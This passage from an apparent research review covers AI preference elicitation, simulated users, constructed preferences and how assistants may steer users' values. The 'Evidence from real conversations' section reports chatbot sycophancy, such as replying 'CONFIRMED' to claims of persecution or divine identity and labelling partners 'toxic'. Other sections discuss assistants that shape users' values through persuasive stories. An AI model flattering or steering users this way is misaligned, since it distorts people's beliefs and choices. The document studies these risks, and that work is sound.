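To use the formula, a system needs a list of features and a probability for each possible set of weights. Earlier Bayesian methods required someone to supply the features. With OPEN, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, gave this job to GPT-4 and left the arithmetic to a conventional statistical model. They tested it on news recommendations, where it works as follows:

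1. GPT-4 lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science.
2. It ranks the features by importance. The prior, which is the set of probabilities before any answers, allows features near the top of the ranking to have larger weights, positive or negative.
3. The Bayesian model considers comparisons between two options, each with two of the ten features. There are 45 such options and 990 ways to pair them. It picks the pair with the highest expected information gain.
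4. GPT-4 turns the pair into an ordinary question and writes an example article for each option.
5. The person chooses, and the model updates its probabilities.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 identifies the features of each one, and the Bradley-Terry model calculates which the person is more likely to prefer.

Exact updating is impractical with ten continuous weights, so OPEN uses an approximation called a particle filter. It draws many random sets of weights, called "particles", from the prior and gives each one influence in proportion to how probable it made the person's choice. After Dana picks the nonstop, for example, a particle with the parent's weights counts more than twice as much as one with the student's. OPEN then fits a bell curve to the particles, taking their influence into account, and draws new ones from it so that a few particles don't end up with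 nearly all the influence.

About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose between *New York Times* articles in 15 pairs. As in GATE, faster improvement earned a higher score. The Bayesian model made better predictions than GPT-4 from the same answers to OPEN's questions. This fits Qiu and colleagues' later finding that language models hardly improve as evidence about a user accumulates. OPEN's comparisons were also more useful to the Bayesian model than comparisons GPT-4 generated on its own.

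When GPT-4 made the predictions, however, open questions did far better than comparisons of either kind. A free answer can mention several interests and explain them, and a language model can use all of that. A comparison gives only a choice between A and B, which is most useful to a program that tracks weights exactly. OPEN, which combined comparisons with Bayesian prediction, had the best results overall, but its Bayesian model couldn't take free answers as input, so the study did not test open questions with Bayesian prediction.

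The wording mattered too. Predictions were significantly worse for a group that saw OPEN's comparisons as raw lists of features and had to interpret them without GPT-4's help. One participant in this group reported being "thoroughly confused". People's own rankings of the ten features also predicted their choices poorly, so ranking could not replace the questions. But some people who answered GPT-4's open questions complained that it repeated itself or ignored what they had said.

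### BED-LLM

OPEN uses a fixed list of ten features, so if none of them captures why a person reads an article, no comparison will reveal the reason. BED-LLM (Bayesian experimental design with large language models) replaces the list with hypotheses about the person, written in ordinary language. At each turn, a language model writes several hypotheses that fit the conversation so far. The system checks them against every earlier answer and discards any that conflict. The language model then proposes multiple-choice questions and estimates how someone matching each hypothesis would answer. From these estimates, the system calculates each question's expected information gain and asks the question with the highest.

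Choudhury and colleagues first tested this on the game 20 Questions, with one language model asking and another answering. On average, BED-LLM won 37.4 percentage points more games than the same language models did when simply told to ask good questions. When GPT-4o had to identify celebrities, the results were:

| How the system chose its questions | Games won |
|---|---|
| Simple prompting | 45% |
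| GPT-4o picked from BED-LLM's candidate questions | 50% |
| Full method, but without discarding conflicting hypotheses | 52% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 63% |
| Full BED-LLM | 86% |

The third row shows how much it matters to check hypotheses against earlier answers. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male and still proposed Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. With one model, the extra work increased the time for 100 games from 26 minutes with simple prompting to about two and a half hours.

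Taste is vaguer than a celebrity's fixed attributes. For a test on film preferences, the researchers took the ratings of 200 real people from MovieLens, a public dataset, and had a language model write a paragraph about each person's taste. Another model then played the person, answered five multiple-choice questions, and scored ten recommended films from 1 to 5 after each answer. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from simple prompting, though prompting was more competitive than in 20 Questions. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer did no better than prompting, as the ice cream example would suggest.

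### GUIDE

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026), a system that recommends investment portfolios, builds on OPEN by choosing among different types of question. It can ask the user to choose between two portfolios, ask which of two considerations matters more, or check for a firm rule, such as a limit on risk. It can also interpret free text, which OPEN could not. Every answer updates the same set of 200 particles, so the system can compare all the types of question on one scale.

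That scale measures uncertainty about how the portfolios rank for the person, not about the weights. A question about something that cannot change the ranking therefore does not reduce this uncertainty, even if the system knows little about the answer. In this respect GUIDE's measure is closer to value of information than OPEN's, but it still rewards questions that only settle the order of the lowest-ranked portfolios, which wouldn't affect the recommendation.

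In a conversation, GUIDE first looks for considerations that matter to the investor, then works out how much each one matters. Before the second stage, it adjusts its estimates using patterns from a survey of American investors, such as older people having shorter time horizons.

The researchers tested GUIDE on five simulated investors, each defined by a hidden set of weights, with 50 runs per investor and 15 questions per run. The system chose from 75 portfolios. Its score was regret, the difference in value to the investor between the best portfolio and the one it recommended, so lower is better.

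| Average regret after | 1 question | 5 questions | 8 questions | 15 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN | 0.678 | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.455 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only, no survey or first stage | 0.442 | 0.233 | 0.111 | 0.077 |
| GUIDE, comparisons only | 0.279 | 0.042 | 0.025 | 0.027 |
| GUIDE, all question types | 0.278 | 0.038 | 0.056 | 0.081 |

GUIDE improved much faster than OPEN, but mixing question types doesn't explain this. A version limited to comparisons did almost as well as the full version through the fifth question and clearly better from the eighth. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that late questions of a less-used type can disturb an already good estimate. In normal use GUIDE would stop once the ranking had settled, but the test made it ask all 15 questions.

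Adding the survey alone to the version in the second row left regret almost unchanged, at 0.444 after one question and 0.237 after five. Regret fell much more when the researchers also added the first stage. This suggests that finding out what an investor cares about improved the early recommendations more than adding new ways to measure it. For Dana, the equivalent would be to let her bring up the stroller before asking about the price of a stop.

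The comparison with OPEN was also uneven. GUIDE used Claude Opus 4.7, while OPEN used the smaller GPT-5.4-mini and had to describe portfolios by ten yes-or-no features that GPT-5.4-mini had generated. The simulated investors also scored each portfolio by a weighted sum of its features, as GUIDE assumes, but real investors may not. Tiwari and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

### The trouble with simulated users

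GATE and OPEN learned from real people, whereas BED-LLM and GUIDE questioned language models that simulated people. Simulation is cheap, gives researchers a known right answer to check against, and avoids testing an unfinished system on the public. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) point out that a dialogue system launched without extensive training may fail even on a platform with millions of users.

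In their own study, they trained a small language model to ask about film tastes, starting with general questions about genre and moving on to specific ones about directors. To create the training data, they took complete profiles of film fans and removed one detail at a time, the most specific first. For each detail, a larger model wrote a question that would recover it, and the small model learned to ask these questions in reverse order. To test the small model, they had another language model answer its questions from the full profile, or reply "I don't know" if the profile had no answer.

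A simulated user of this kind has its preferences written down before the conversation starts. It doesn't get bored, misremember what it liked or contradict itself unless the researchers design it to. Dana may do all three, and she may not have an opinion about 6 a.m. flights until someone asks. A method that depends on many precise answers can therefore look better in simulation than it would with her.

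Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, measured some of these differences. They had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks, and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The simulated customers were too cooperative. They gave complete information at the start, showed little real uncertainty, and changed course without objecting when the assistant made a mistake. This made the assistant look more successful than it was with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models were not reliably better simulators. The human customers were following a script, so the gap may be wider when people express their own preferences.

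The bias can go in either direction, so researchers can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with Americans working with the same kind of assistant. Simulation underestimated the assistant's success on the hardest tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Simulated users may still be good enough to show which of several methods works best on average. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people talk with four chatbots, some of them personalised, and had GPT-4o play each person in a copy of the experiment. The simulated users ranked the chatbots in roughly the same overall order as the real ones, but they predicted an individual's judgements far less well than the person's own repeated judgements did. Li and colleagues also tested GATE on simulated people. The methods that did well with simulated people generally did well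 with real participants on the article and email tasks, but not on moral reasoning. Simulation seems weakest at predicting individuals, which is a problem for testing an assistant that has to learn one person's values.

Another problem with BED-LLM's film test is that a language model also scored the recommendations. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) asked people which parts of a personalised research tool's output they liked, then had four language models predict their answers. The predictions were no better than always guessing the more common answer. The judge in the film test had an easier job because it could read the person's full profile. But a language model had written that profile, and the scoring didn't use the person's actual ratings. Some of those ratings could have been set aside to check the recommendations without relying on another model's opinion.

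## Does talking about values reveal them or shape them?

If Dana has no view about 6 a.m. flights until her assistant asks, the way it asks may affect the view she forms. Psychologists use the term "constructed preference" for a preference that someone forms while answering a question or making a choice.

Slovic's review of experiments in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) favours the view that people's values take shape when someone asks about them, at least for complex and unfamiliar choices. He contrasts this with two views in which the values already exist and people either know them perfectly or report them perhaps with some error. The three views correspond, in that order, to the baseball umpires in the joke that opens the paper: one says pitches are nothing until he calls them, one calls them as they are, and one calls them as he sees them. The Bayesian methods described earlier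 assume that values already exist and that answers report them with some error.

### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 male students pairs of imaginary bets. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. On average the two bets pay almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94. The students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket for each, and named the lowest price they would sell it for.

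If a student had a fixed value for each bet, he should have put the higher price on the bet he chose. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they later priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. Careless mistakes would not run so strongly in one direction. The students also felt just as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others.

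Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the pattern to how people work out each answer. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downward for the risk, but not by enough. The students' prices for long shots averaged $3.56 above what the bets were worth, while their prices for safe bets averaged 7 cents below. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

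The effect persisted when people played for real money. In another of their experiments, 14 men played the bets on a roulette wheel after seeing each one three times with reminders of their earlier answers. They still priced the long shot higher in 56% of the cases where they had chosen the safe bet. Slovic describes how the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in this research, designed experiments to remove them, and kept finding reversals. Other economists eventually eliminated the effect in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback, and paid heavily for inconsistency. Enough practice can therefore make preferences consistent, but most people don't get that much practice at choosing a surgeon or a house. By the time Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) edited a book that is also called *The Construction of Preference*, the idea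 had spread to law, marketing and environmental policy.

### What this means for a system that asks questions

Dana flies to Denver every month and sees how her choices turn out, so her preferences about that trip are probably fairly settled. They are probably less settled for her first flight with a baby.

Suppose the assistant offers Dana the $400 nonstop or the $250 one-stop flight, and she takes the nonstop. Her choice implies that the nonstop is worth at least $150 more to her. But when the assistant asks how much extra she would pay for it, she says $80. Slovic describes a similar conflict over road safety. When people chose between two programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% would have picked that programme. Slovic's explanation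 is that people give the most important feature more weight when they choose than when they adjust one number to balance another.

An assistant using the Bradley-Terry model would treat the gap between $150 and $80 as random error and estimate a value in between. That estimate would depend on how many questions of each kind it asked. Asking more questions of one kind would make the estimate look more certain, because Dana's answers would agree with each other, but it wouldn't remove the effect of the format. The assistant can at least detect the problem by asking about an important trade-off in both formats. If the answers conflict, it should tell Dana, because the conflict shows that she hasn't yet decided what the nonstop is worth.

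Answering a question about a preference can also change that preference. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews experiments in which people valued an option more after choosing it and valued the rejected option less. This happened mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. A system that selects questions for their information gain focuses on such preferences, since it learns little from asking about settled ones. It is therefore likely to ask about the preferences its questions influence most.

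It is less clear how long a constructed preference lasts. Simon et al. (2008) suggest that people construct preferences to serve the immediate decision, and that these preferences don't constrain later ones. If so, Dana's answer about the baby's first flight may be useful for booking that flight but unreliable as a general rule in her profile.

### Helping people work out what they want

If questions shape people's answers anyway, one response is to shape them deliberately and carefully. Slovic and his colleagues argued for this approach in surveys that ask people to put a money value on clean air or wetlands. They thought the designers of such surveys should see themselves as architects helping to build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists trying to uncover one without altering it.

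*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) applies this idea to AI with a system called Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment (IRDA). In the first study, participants watched a blue agent pick apples on a small grid that it shared with three other agents. Each of the four owned a quarter of the grid. The participants had to teach the system what it means for the blue agent to behave "respectfully", a word that most people use without a definition ready.

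The system works in two loops. In the preference construction loop, it sorts a large collection of the agent's behaviour into groups of similar episodes and shows the person a typical episode from each. The person says whether the agent was respectful and why. A language model then guesses which features the person is relying on and suggests others. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), an earlier version of the work, gives an example in which the system guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then prompts them to consider whether it picks up garbage or steals apples. After replying, the person can judge the first episodes again if their idea of respect has changed.

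Next comes the uncertainty reduction loop. The language model reads the whole conversation and estimates, for each new episode, the probability p₁ that the person would call it respectful and the probability p₀ that they would call it disrespectful. Its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|

The uncertainty is 0.9 if the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, and 0.1 if they are 0.95 and 0.05. The system asks the person about the episode with the highest uncertainty, adds their explanation to the conversation, and repeats until the highest uncertainty falls below a threshold. The language model and the transcript then serve together as the person's reward function.

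### What 30 participants can show

The study of respect had 21 participants. A second study, with nine other participants, was about whom a self-driving car should put at risk in an unavoidable accident. After the dialogue, each person judged 50 cases. The researchers used 20 of these to compare IRDA with a version that had the person's explanations but no reflective dialogue.

| Study | With reflection | Without reflection | Difference (95% interval) |
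|---|---|---|---|
| Respect, 21 people | 68% | 59% | 9 points (5 to 13) |
| Self-driving car, 9 people | 65% | 53% | 12 points (4 to 27) |

The scores in the first row give equal weight to accuracy on respectful and disrespectful cases, so guessing would score 50%. Because the researchers tested both methods on the same people, 21 participants were enough to show that the gain in the first study was unlikely to be due to chance. The second study had nine participants, too few to show how large the gain was, and its interval runs from slight to very large. All 30 participants came from one university, and none was older than 39. According to the 2025 paper, the system used GPT-3.5, an early language model, so a current one might predict better with or without reflection.

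Participants in the first study needed individual models. They used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair of people relied on the same set. A neural network trained on everyone's answers together scored 48%. In the car study, people agreed more, and networks trained on 30 judgements from each person reached 79%, compared with 65% for IRDA. IRDA used only six examples per person, so its advantage is that it takes less of people's time.

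The reason reflection helped is less clear. Only seven of the 21 participants, and one of the nine, judged the first episodes again, so revised judgements can't account for much of the gain. The reflective version also contained more text, because it included people's replies to the suggested features. Those replies may have described definitions people already had.

They may also have recorded a definition that the system had just helped create. Participants judged the test cases only after the dialogue. If the suggestion about garbage persuaded someone that respectful agents clean up, that person would apply the new rule to the test cases. The system would predict their answers well because its input included the conversation that changed their mind, while the version without reflection would miss the change. In interviews, several participants said the suggestions had led them to revise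 their definitions, while others kept their original views. Blair and colleagues see the revisions as people refining what they mean. Testing participants before the dialogue as well would have shown how much their judgments changed, and giving another group different suggestions would have shown whether the suggestions determined the direction of the change.

### Asking which value is wiser

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) goes further by having people compare values. Its method, moral graph elicitation, is meant to produce guidance for a chatbot that serves many people, but it starts with an interview of one person. A GPT-4 chatbot asks the person what a good answer to a difficult question should take into account. Participants chose among questions from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose son won't do his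 homework, and someone asking about the weapons used in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol.

The chatbot interviewer looks for the value behind an opinion. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that matters to them for its own sake. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, wanting a place "quiet enough for a real conversation" may express a value, while "open on Mondays" is only a practical requirement. If a participant offers a slogan, the chatbot asks what good thing it protects, when they have lived by it, or whom they admire for living by it. It then writes a "values card", a short list of what the person pays attention to, which they can edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who began with "Abortion is murder".

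Next, GPT-4 writes a story about an imaginary person who moves from one participant's value to another's. Participants read three such stories and say whether the person in each became wiser. The person counts as wiser if the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with something else that matters. When a majority says yes, the system draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network is called the moral graph. To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. Applied to the moral graph, it passes support for one value on to any value that people judged wiser.

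The trial involved 500 people chosen to represent the US by age, sex and political affiliation. They spent a median of 15 minutes each and together produced a graph of 85 distinct values connected by 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Afterwards, 89% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value had a fair position in the graph. Many said they now had a clearer idea of what mattered to them.

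These figures show that people liked the process, but not that the graph describes values they already held. GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change sound like a plausible gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway participants. One participant called abortion murder and told the girl not to go through with it, which the researchers' rating prompt scored as the most ideological answer to the abortion question. That participant's card went into a part of the graph where the winning value, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasizes the individual's own conscience. That value may be a deeper version of what the participant believed, but it could also lead a chatbot to give the girl quite different advice from the participant's.

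Dana's assistant could use the same technique with much less at stake. She says she always flies cheap. The assistant tells her about a mother who used to count every dollar and came to see that arriving rested was a gift to her child. Dana agrees that the mother grew wiser, and she starts buying more expensive tickets. An equally touching story could describe a mother who stopped paying for comfort and put the money into a college fund.

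### Evidence from real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, looked for signs of steering in ordinary chatbot use by analysing 1.5 million conversations with the company's Claude models from one week in December 2025. A small language model filtered out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as technical requests. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three separate risks, namely that the conversation might distort the user's beliefs about reality, their value judgements, or their actions. The risk to value judgements is rated "none" if the AI helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives, and "severe" if users systematically hand their moral judgements over to it.

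Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks were much more common in conversations about personal matters. They occurred in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Conversations about what someone values are much more like those about relationships and lifestyle.

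Flattery was the most common way the AI put beliefs at risk. In some conversations it responded to claims of persecution or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". In others it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user wanted from the relationship. It also wrote romantic messages that users appeared to send word for word, and some users came back to say that the message "wasn't me". Anthropic's summary, *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, notes that in most of these cases people actively and repeatedly sought the AI's guidance.

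Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user expressing regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements. This last result is only weakly reassuring, because a person who has adopted someone else's values has no obvious reason to complain, and the researchers could see only one conversation at a time, with no record of what the user valued before.

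The findings about approval matter most for a system that learns from feedback. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. The researchers also tested a preference model, a program developers use in training to predict which answers people will favour. Although it was trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it sometimes rated the riskier answer higher. If Dana's assistant treats her approval as proof that it has understood her, it may learn to tell her what she wants to hear.

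The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how much the AI changed anyone's mind. Some of these users might have reached the same conclusions with a friend or a search engine. A language model produced the ratings, which were within one level of human raters' over 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels. The risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users gave feedback on, but the mix of people giving feedback may also have changed.

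Randomised experiments can separate influence from coincidence. Kanwal and Tran cite two on Facebook. In one, with 689,003 users, altering what people saw in their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. In the other, conducted before the 2018 US election, people who lost access to Facebook followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. These experiments show that a system can affect people without arguing with them, although a feed influences people differently from a conversation. A similar experiment with Dana's assistant could assign users at random to different styles of questioning and compare their stated values afterwards.

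IRDA shows why such a comparison is necessary. Its dialogue looks harmless by Sharma and colleagues' ratings because it offers other perspectives and leaves the decision to the person. But the particular perspectives it offers can still influence people.

### Telling help from steering

Slovic discusses a similar problem in medicine. Doctors seem to respect patients' autonomy when they explain the options and let the patients decide. The philosopher Douglas MacLean argued that if patients construct their preferences during that conversation, the doctor is helping to construct them. He thought doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he gave no simple rules for it.

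One practical test is to frame a question in opposing ways and see whether the answer stays the same. For the moral graph, researchers could show half the participants a story in which someone moves from thrift to comfort, and the other half an equally persuasive story in the opposite direction. If 80% of each group said that the person had become wiser, the stories would be producing the judgements. If most people approved of one direction and rejected the other, the result would reveal more about their values. The assistant can't make Dana forget the first version of a question, but it can present the best case for both kinds of flight, vary which comes first, and compare the flight she chooses with how much she would pay for each. Stable answers are reassuring but not conclusive, because every version may leave out the same consideration.

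Another test is whether Dana would endorse the change if she knew how it came about. The assistant might say, "You started choosing nonstops after I told you a story about a tired mother. Do you still want me to book them?" She might reply that the story helped her notice how exhausting the layovers were. She might also feel manipulated, especially if she learned the airline had paid for the story. This test detects methods that work only while they are hidden. It is less useful against open flattery, which people can recognise and still enjoy.

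### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran turn such tests into a formal proposal, Constructive Alignment. They start from the view that AI systems will inevitably affect what people want, so designers should regulate the influence instead of trying to eliminate it. Their model tracks a person's preferences and beliefs over time, and it separates what a system does from how it presents information and asks questions. The system tries to improve the person's well-being, but within five limits:

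1. **Inner coherence:** it should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and deeper values.
2. **Reflective endorsement:** the person should not reject the course of events when looking back on it.
3. **Bounded influence:** the system should not shift preferences too far or too fast.
4. **Epistemic integrity:** it should not increase the factual errors on which preferences depend.
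5. **Empowerment under uncertainty:** the less sure it is of what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

The third limit compares the person's expected preferences with what they would have been under a baseline system:

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | system], E[θₜ | baseline])

Here θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, E for the expected value, and d for a measure of distance. One rule caps Δ at every step, and another caps its total. Suppose the baseline assistant lists flights without comment, and with it Dana would keep paying $150 to avoid a stop. With an assistant that tells stories, the amount rises to $160 after one month, $180 after two and $210 after three. Δ is then $10, $30 and $60, for a total of $100. A cap of $50 at each step would allow the first two months and rule out the third.

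No one can observe what Dana would have wanted with the other assistant. A company could estimate the average effect by giving the plain list to a random group of users, but it would not know the effect on her. The choice of baseline is also a value judgement. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor. They accept that limiting change can be wrong when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They leave the distance measure, the caps and the baseline open, and they have not built or tested a system that follows the five rules.

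A deeper problem with reflective endorsement is that Kanwal and Tran measure it by the preferences a person has at the end, which the system may have shaped. Two assistants might book Dana the same expensive nonstops. One says little, and she later regrets a third of the bookings. The other keeps telling her that good parents never accept a layover, until she believes it and regrets none of them. The second assistant scores better on endorsement, so a system that aims to minimise her regret could do so by changing her mind instead of booking flights that suit her better. Explaining the influence to her may not help, because she would judge the explanation by her new standards and might even be grateful for the influence.

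The other limits offer some protection because they don't rely on her approval. A cap on influence would count the change in her preferences whether or not she welcomed it. If the assistant claimed that layovers harm children's health, someone could check the claim against the evidence. But "good parents never accept a layover" is mostly a moral claim, and Kanwal and Tran deliberately excluded moral disagreement from their rule about factual errors.

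An assistant can also record where each preference came from. "Dana brought up the stroller herself" is better evidence of what she values than "Dana agreed that comfort matters after the assistant suggested it". A user model that stores both only as things she cares about loses that difference. Keeping the history lets the assistant ask about comfort again later without suggesting an answer, or lets Dana talk it over with someone who has never heard the assistant's stories.

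## How often do people's preferences change, and how much of the change is noise?

If Dana's assistant asks her about comfort twice, she may give different answers. She may have changed her mind, but people also answer differently for reasons unrelated to their values.

### Why two answers may differ

Suppose Dana said in March that she would accept a layover to save $150, but said in June that she wouldn't. At least six things could explain this, and the right update to her user model depends on which one is correct.

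| What happened | Example | What the assistant should update |
|---|---|---|
| She learned a fact | Travellers often miss that connection | Her beliefs about that connection, not her values |
| She reflected | She decided that the savings weren't worth the lost evenings | Her weight on layovers |
| Her tastes drifted | Layovers have bothered her a little more each year | Her weight on layovers, gradually |
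| She is trying to change | She has resolved to travel less, but still gives in to cheap fares | Her goal, even if her bookings lag behind it |
| The context differs | She is ill this week | A rule for that context only |
| She wasn't paying attention | She misread the fare while boarding a bus | Nothing |

The fourth row involves a preference about her own preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls for research on such preferences and on how people want their preferences to change.

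The rows can overlap. Kanwal and Tran point out that the passage of time can change a preference even when the outcomes and the information stay the same. Dana may book a 6 a.m. flight a month ahead and wish the night before that she hadn't. The same reversal will happen before her next early flight, so it is closer to a difference in context than to a lasting change.

Dana may also have no preference between the flights. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) counts someone as preferring one thing to another only if the attraction lasts for a reasonable time and survives irrelevant changes in context. By that definition, if her answer flips from week to week, the assistant shouldn't record a preference for either flight.

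When a person's answer to a question changes, the assistant has both answers but not the reason for the difference. Knowing how often people's answers change when little has happened in between helps it judge how seriously to take the new one.

### Who should get the kidney?

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people the same moral questions several times within two weeks. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which one should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life they would gain, their number of children and their past violent crimes. Six of the pairs came back twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The sessions were about 45 hours apart. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three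 sessions, so the results describe the more persistent ones.

The researchers measured how consistently each person answered a repeated pair:

response stability = times the person gave their more common answer ÷ times the pair appeared

Response instability is the percentage of a person's answers to a repeated question that differ from their most common answer. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten has a response instability of 20%. That is more inconsistent than it sounds. An assistant that heard only two of those ten answers, picked at random, would have a 36% chance of hearing them conflict. Even someone who tossed a coin every time would average only about 38% over ten answers, because whichever answer came up more often would count as the stable one.

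Average response instability ranged from about 6% to 20%, depending on the pair of patients. It was lowest when one patient was better on seven of the eight features and significantly higher when equal numbers of features favoured each patient.

Keswani and colleagues also estimated how difficult each pair was for each person. They used the person's other answers to estimate how much weight that person gave each feature, then calculated how close the two patients' scores were. People changed their answers more often when the scores were close. People who considered more features also changed their answers more often, and those who took longer to decide did so somewhat more often.

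These patterns suggest that haste was not the main cause. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, which reports two smaller kidney studies with 19 and 52 people. In the larger study, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. They also saw a window where they could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2% of the time, so misclicks explain little of the inconsistency.

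The Bradley-Terry model predicts that people will sometimes change their answers when two options are close, even if their values stay the same. The two flights offered to Dana the student differ by 0.75 points, so the model predicts that she will pick the worse one 32% of the time. A response instability of 20% corresponds to a difference of about 1.4 points. High instability therefore doesn't show that preferences have changed.

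Close cases make it harder to elicit a person's preferences. Boerstler and colleagues note that answers to these cases reveal the most about where a person's choice switches from one option to the other, but are the least repeatable.

### Did the rule change, or only the answers?

To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session. They then had the models from two sessions judge 10,000 random pairs of patients, and measured how much the models agreed beyond chance:

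model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Low stability is called "model instability". Agreement was lower between sessions further apart, as would be expected if people's rules were changing, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the length of the gap explains very little of the variation in agreement.

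Sixty answers are also too few to determine a person's rule exactly, so two models can disagree even if the person was consistent. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by simulating respondents who always followed the same rule. Models from different sessions agreed on 88% to 89% of pairs for the simulated respondents and on 80% to 81% for real people. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting models to so few answers. The remaining disagreement still combines noise with real change, because the simulated respondents never chose at random. A stricter baseline would give simulated respondents fixed weights and let them make the inconsistent choices that Bradley-Terry predicts.

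Models of two different people matched on 73% to 75% of pairs, which is only about six points lower than people's agreement with their own earlier sessions.

Keswani and colleagues divided their participants at the median of each measure, which produced four groups:

| Answers | Model | People | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a simple rule and relied increasingly on the most important feature |
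| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Also simplified, but from a more complex rule |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout, with little change in the rule |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and kept changing their weights |

People in the first two groups may have simplified their rules because they had worked out what mattered to them, or because they had grown tired of comparing eight features 60 times per session. An assistant should follow the change in the first case and ignore it in the second, but the choices would look the same in both cases.

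The fourth group's weights may have shifted because people answered at random or because they approached each case afresh. They decided faster than the third group, which fits random answering a little better. The size of the shifts is not independent evidence, because the researchers put people in this group for having unstable models. The study's measure of shifting also adds up the changes between sessions, so it can only rise.

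People with less stable answers were harder to predict. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the fourth group than for the first. With GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers trained on answers from all participants, the gap was 5 points. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since no system can predict random variation in a person's answers.

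The change in errors over time is more informative, because noise alone would make predictions bad from the start but no worse later. For the fourth group, the error rate rose significantly as people answered more questions after the training session. This was true for three of the four sessions the researchers trained on. The rise suggests that some of these people's rules were changing, though fatigue could have caused the change.

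### Do changed answers last?

Someone who reconsiders and reaches a new view should usually still hold it a week later. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had 288 people rate six actions that would each sacrifice one person to save five. They rated each action on a seven-point scale, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not", and did so again about a week later. 49% of the ratings changed, by an average of 1.9 points, and 14% crossed the midpoint.

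After another week, 241 of these people rated the dilemmas again. Ratings that had already changed had about three times the odds of changing this time as ratings that had not. If most of the earlier changes had been lasting changes of mind, the ratings that changed should have stabilized. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings. People can forget their reasons or fail to notice them, so 17% is a rough figure. Still, the three waves suggest that most week-to-week changes in these ratings were not reasoned.

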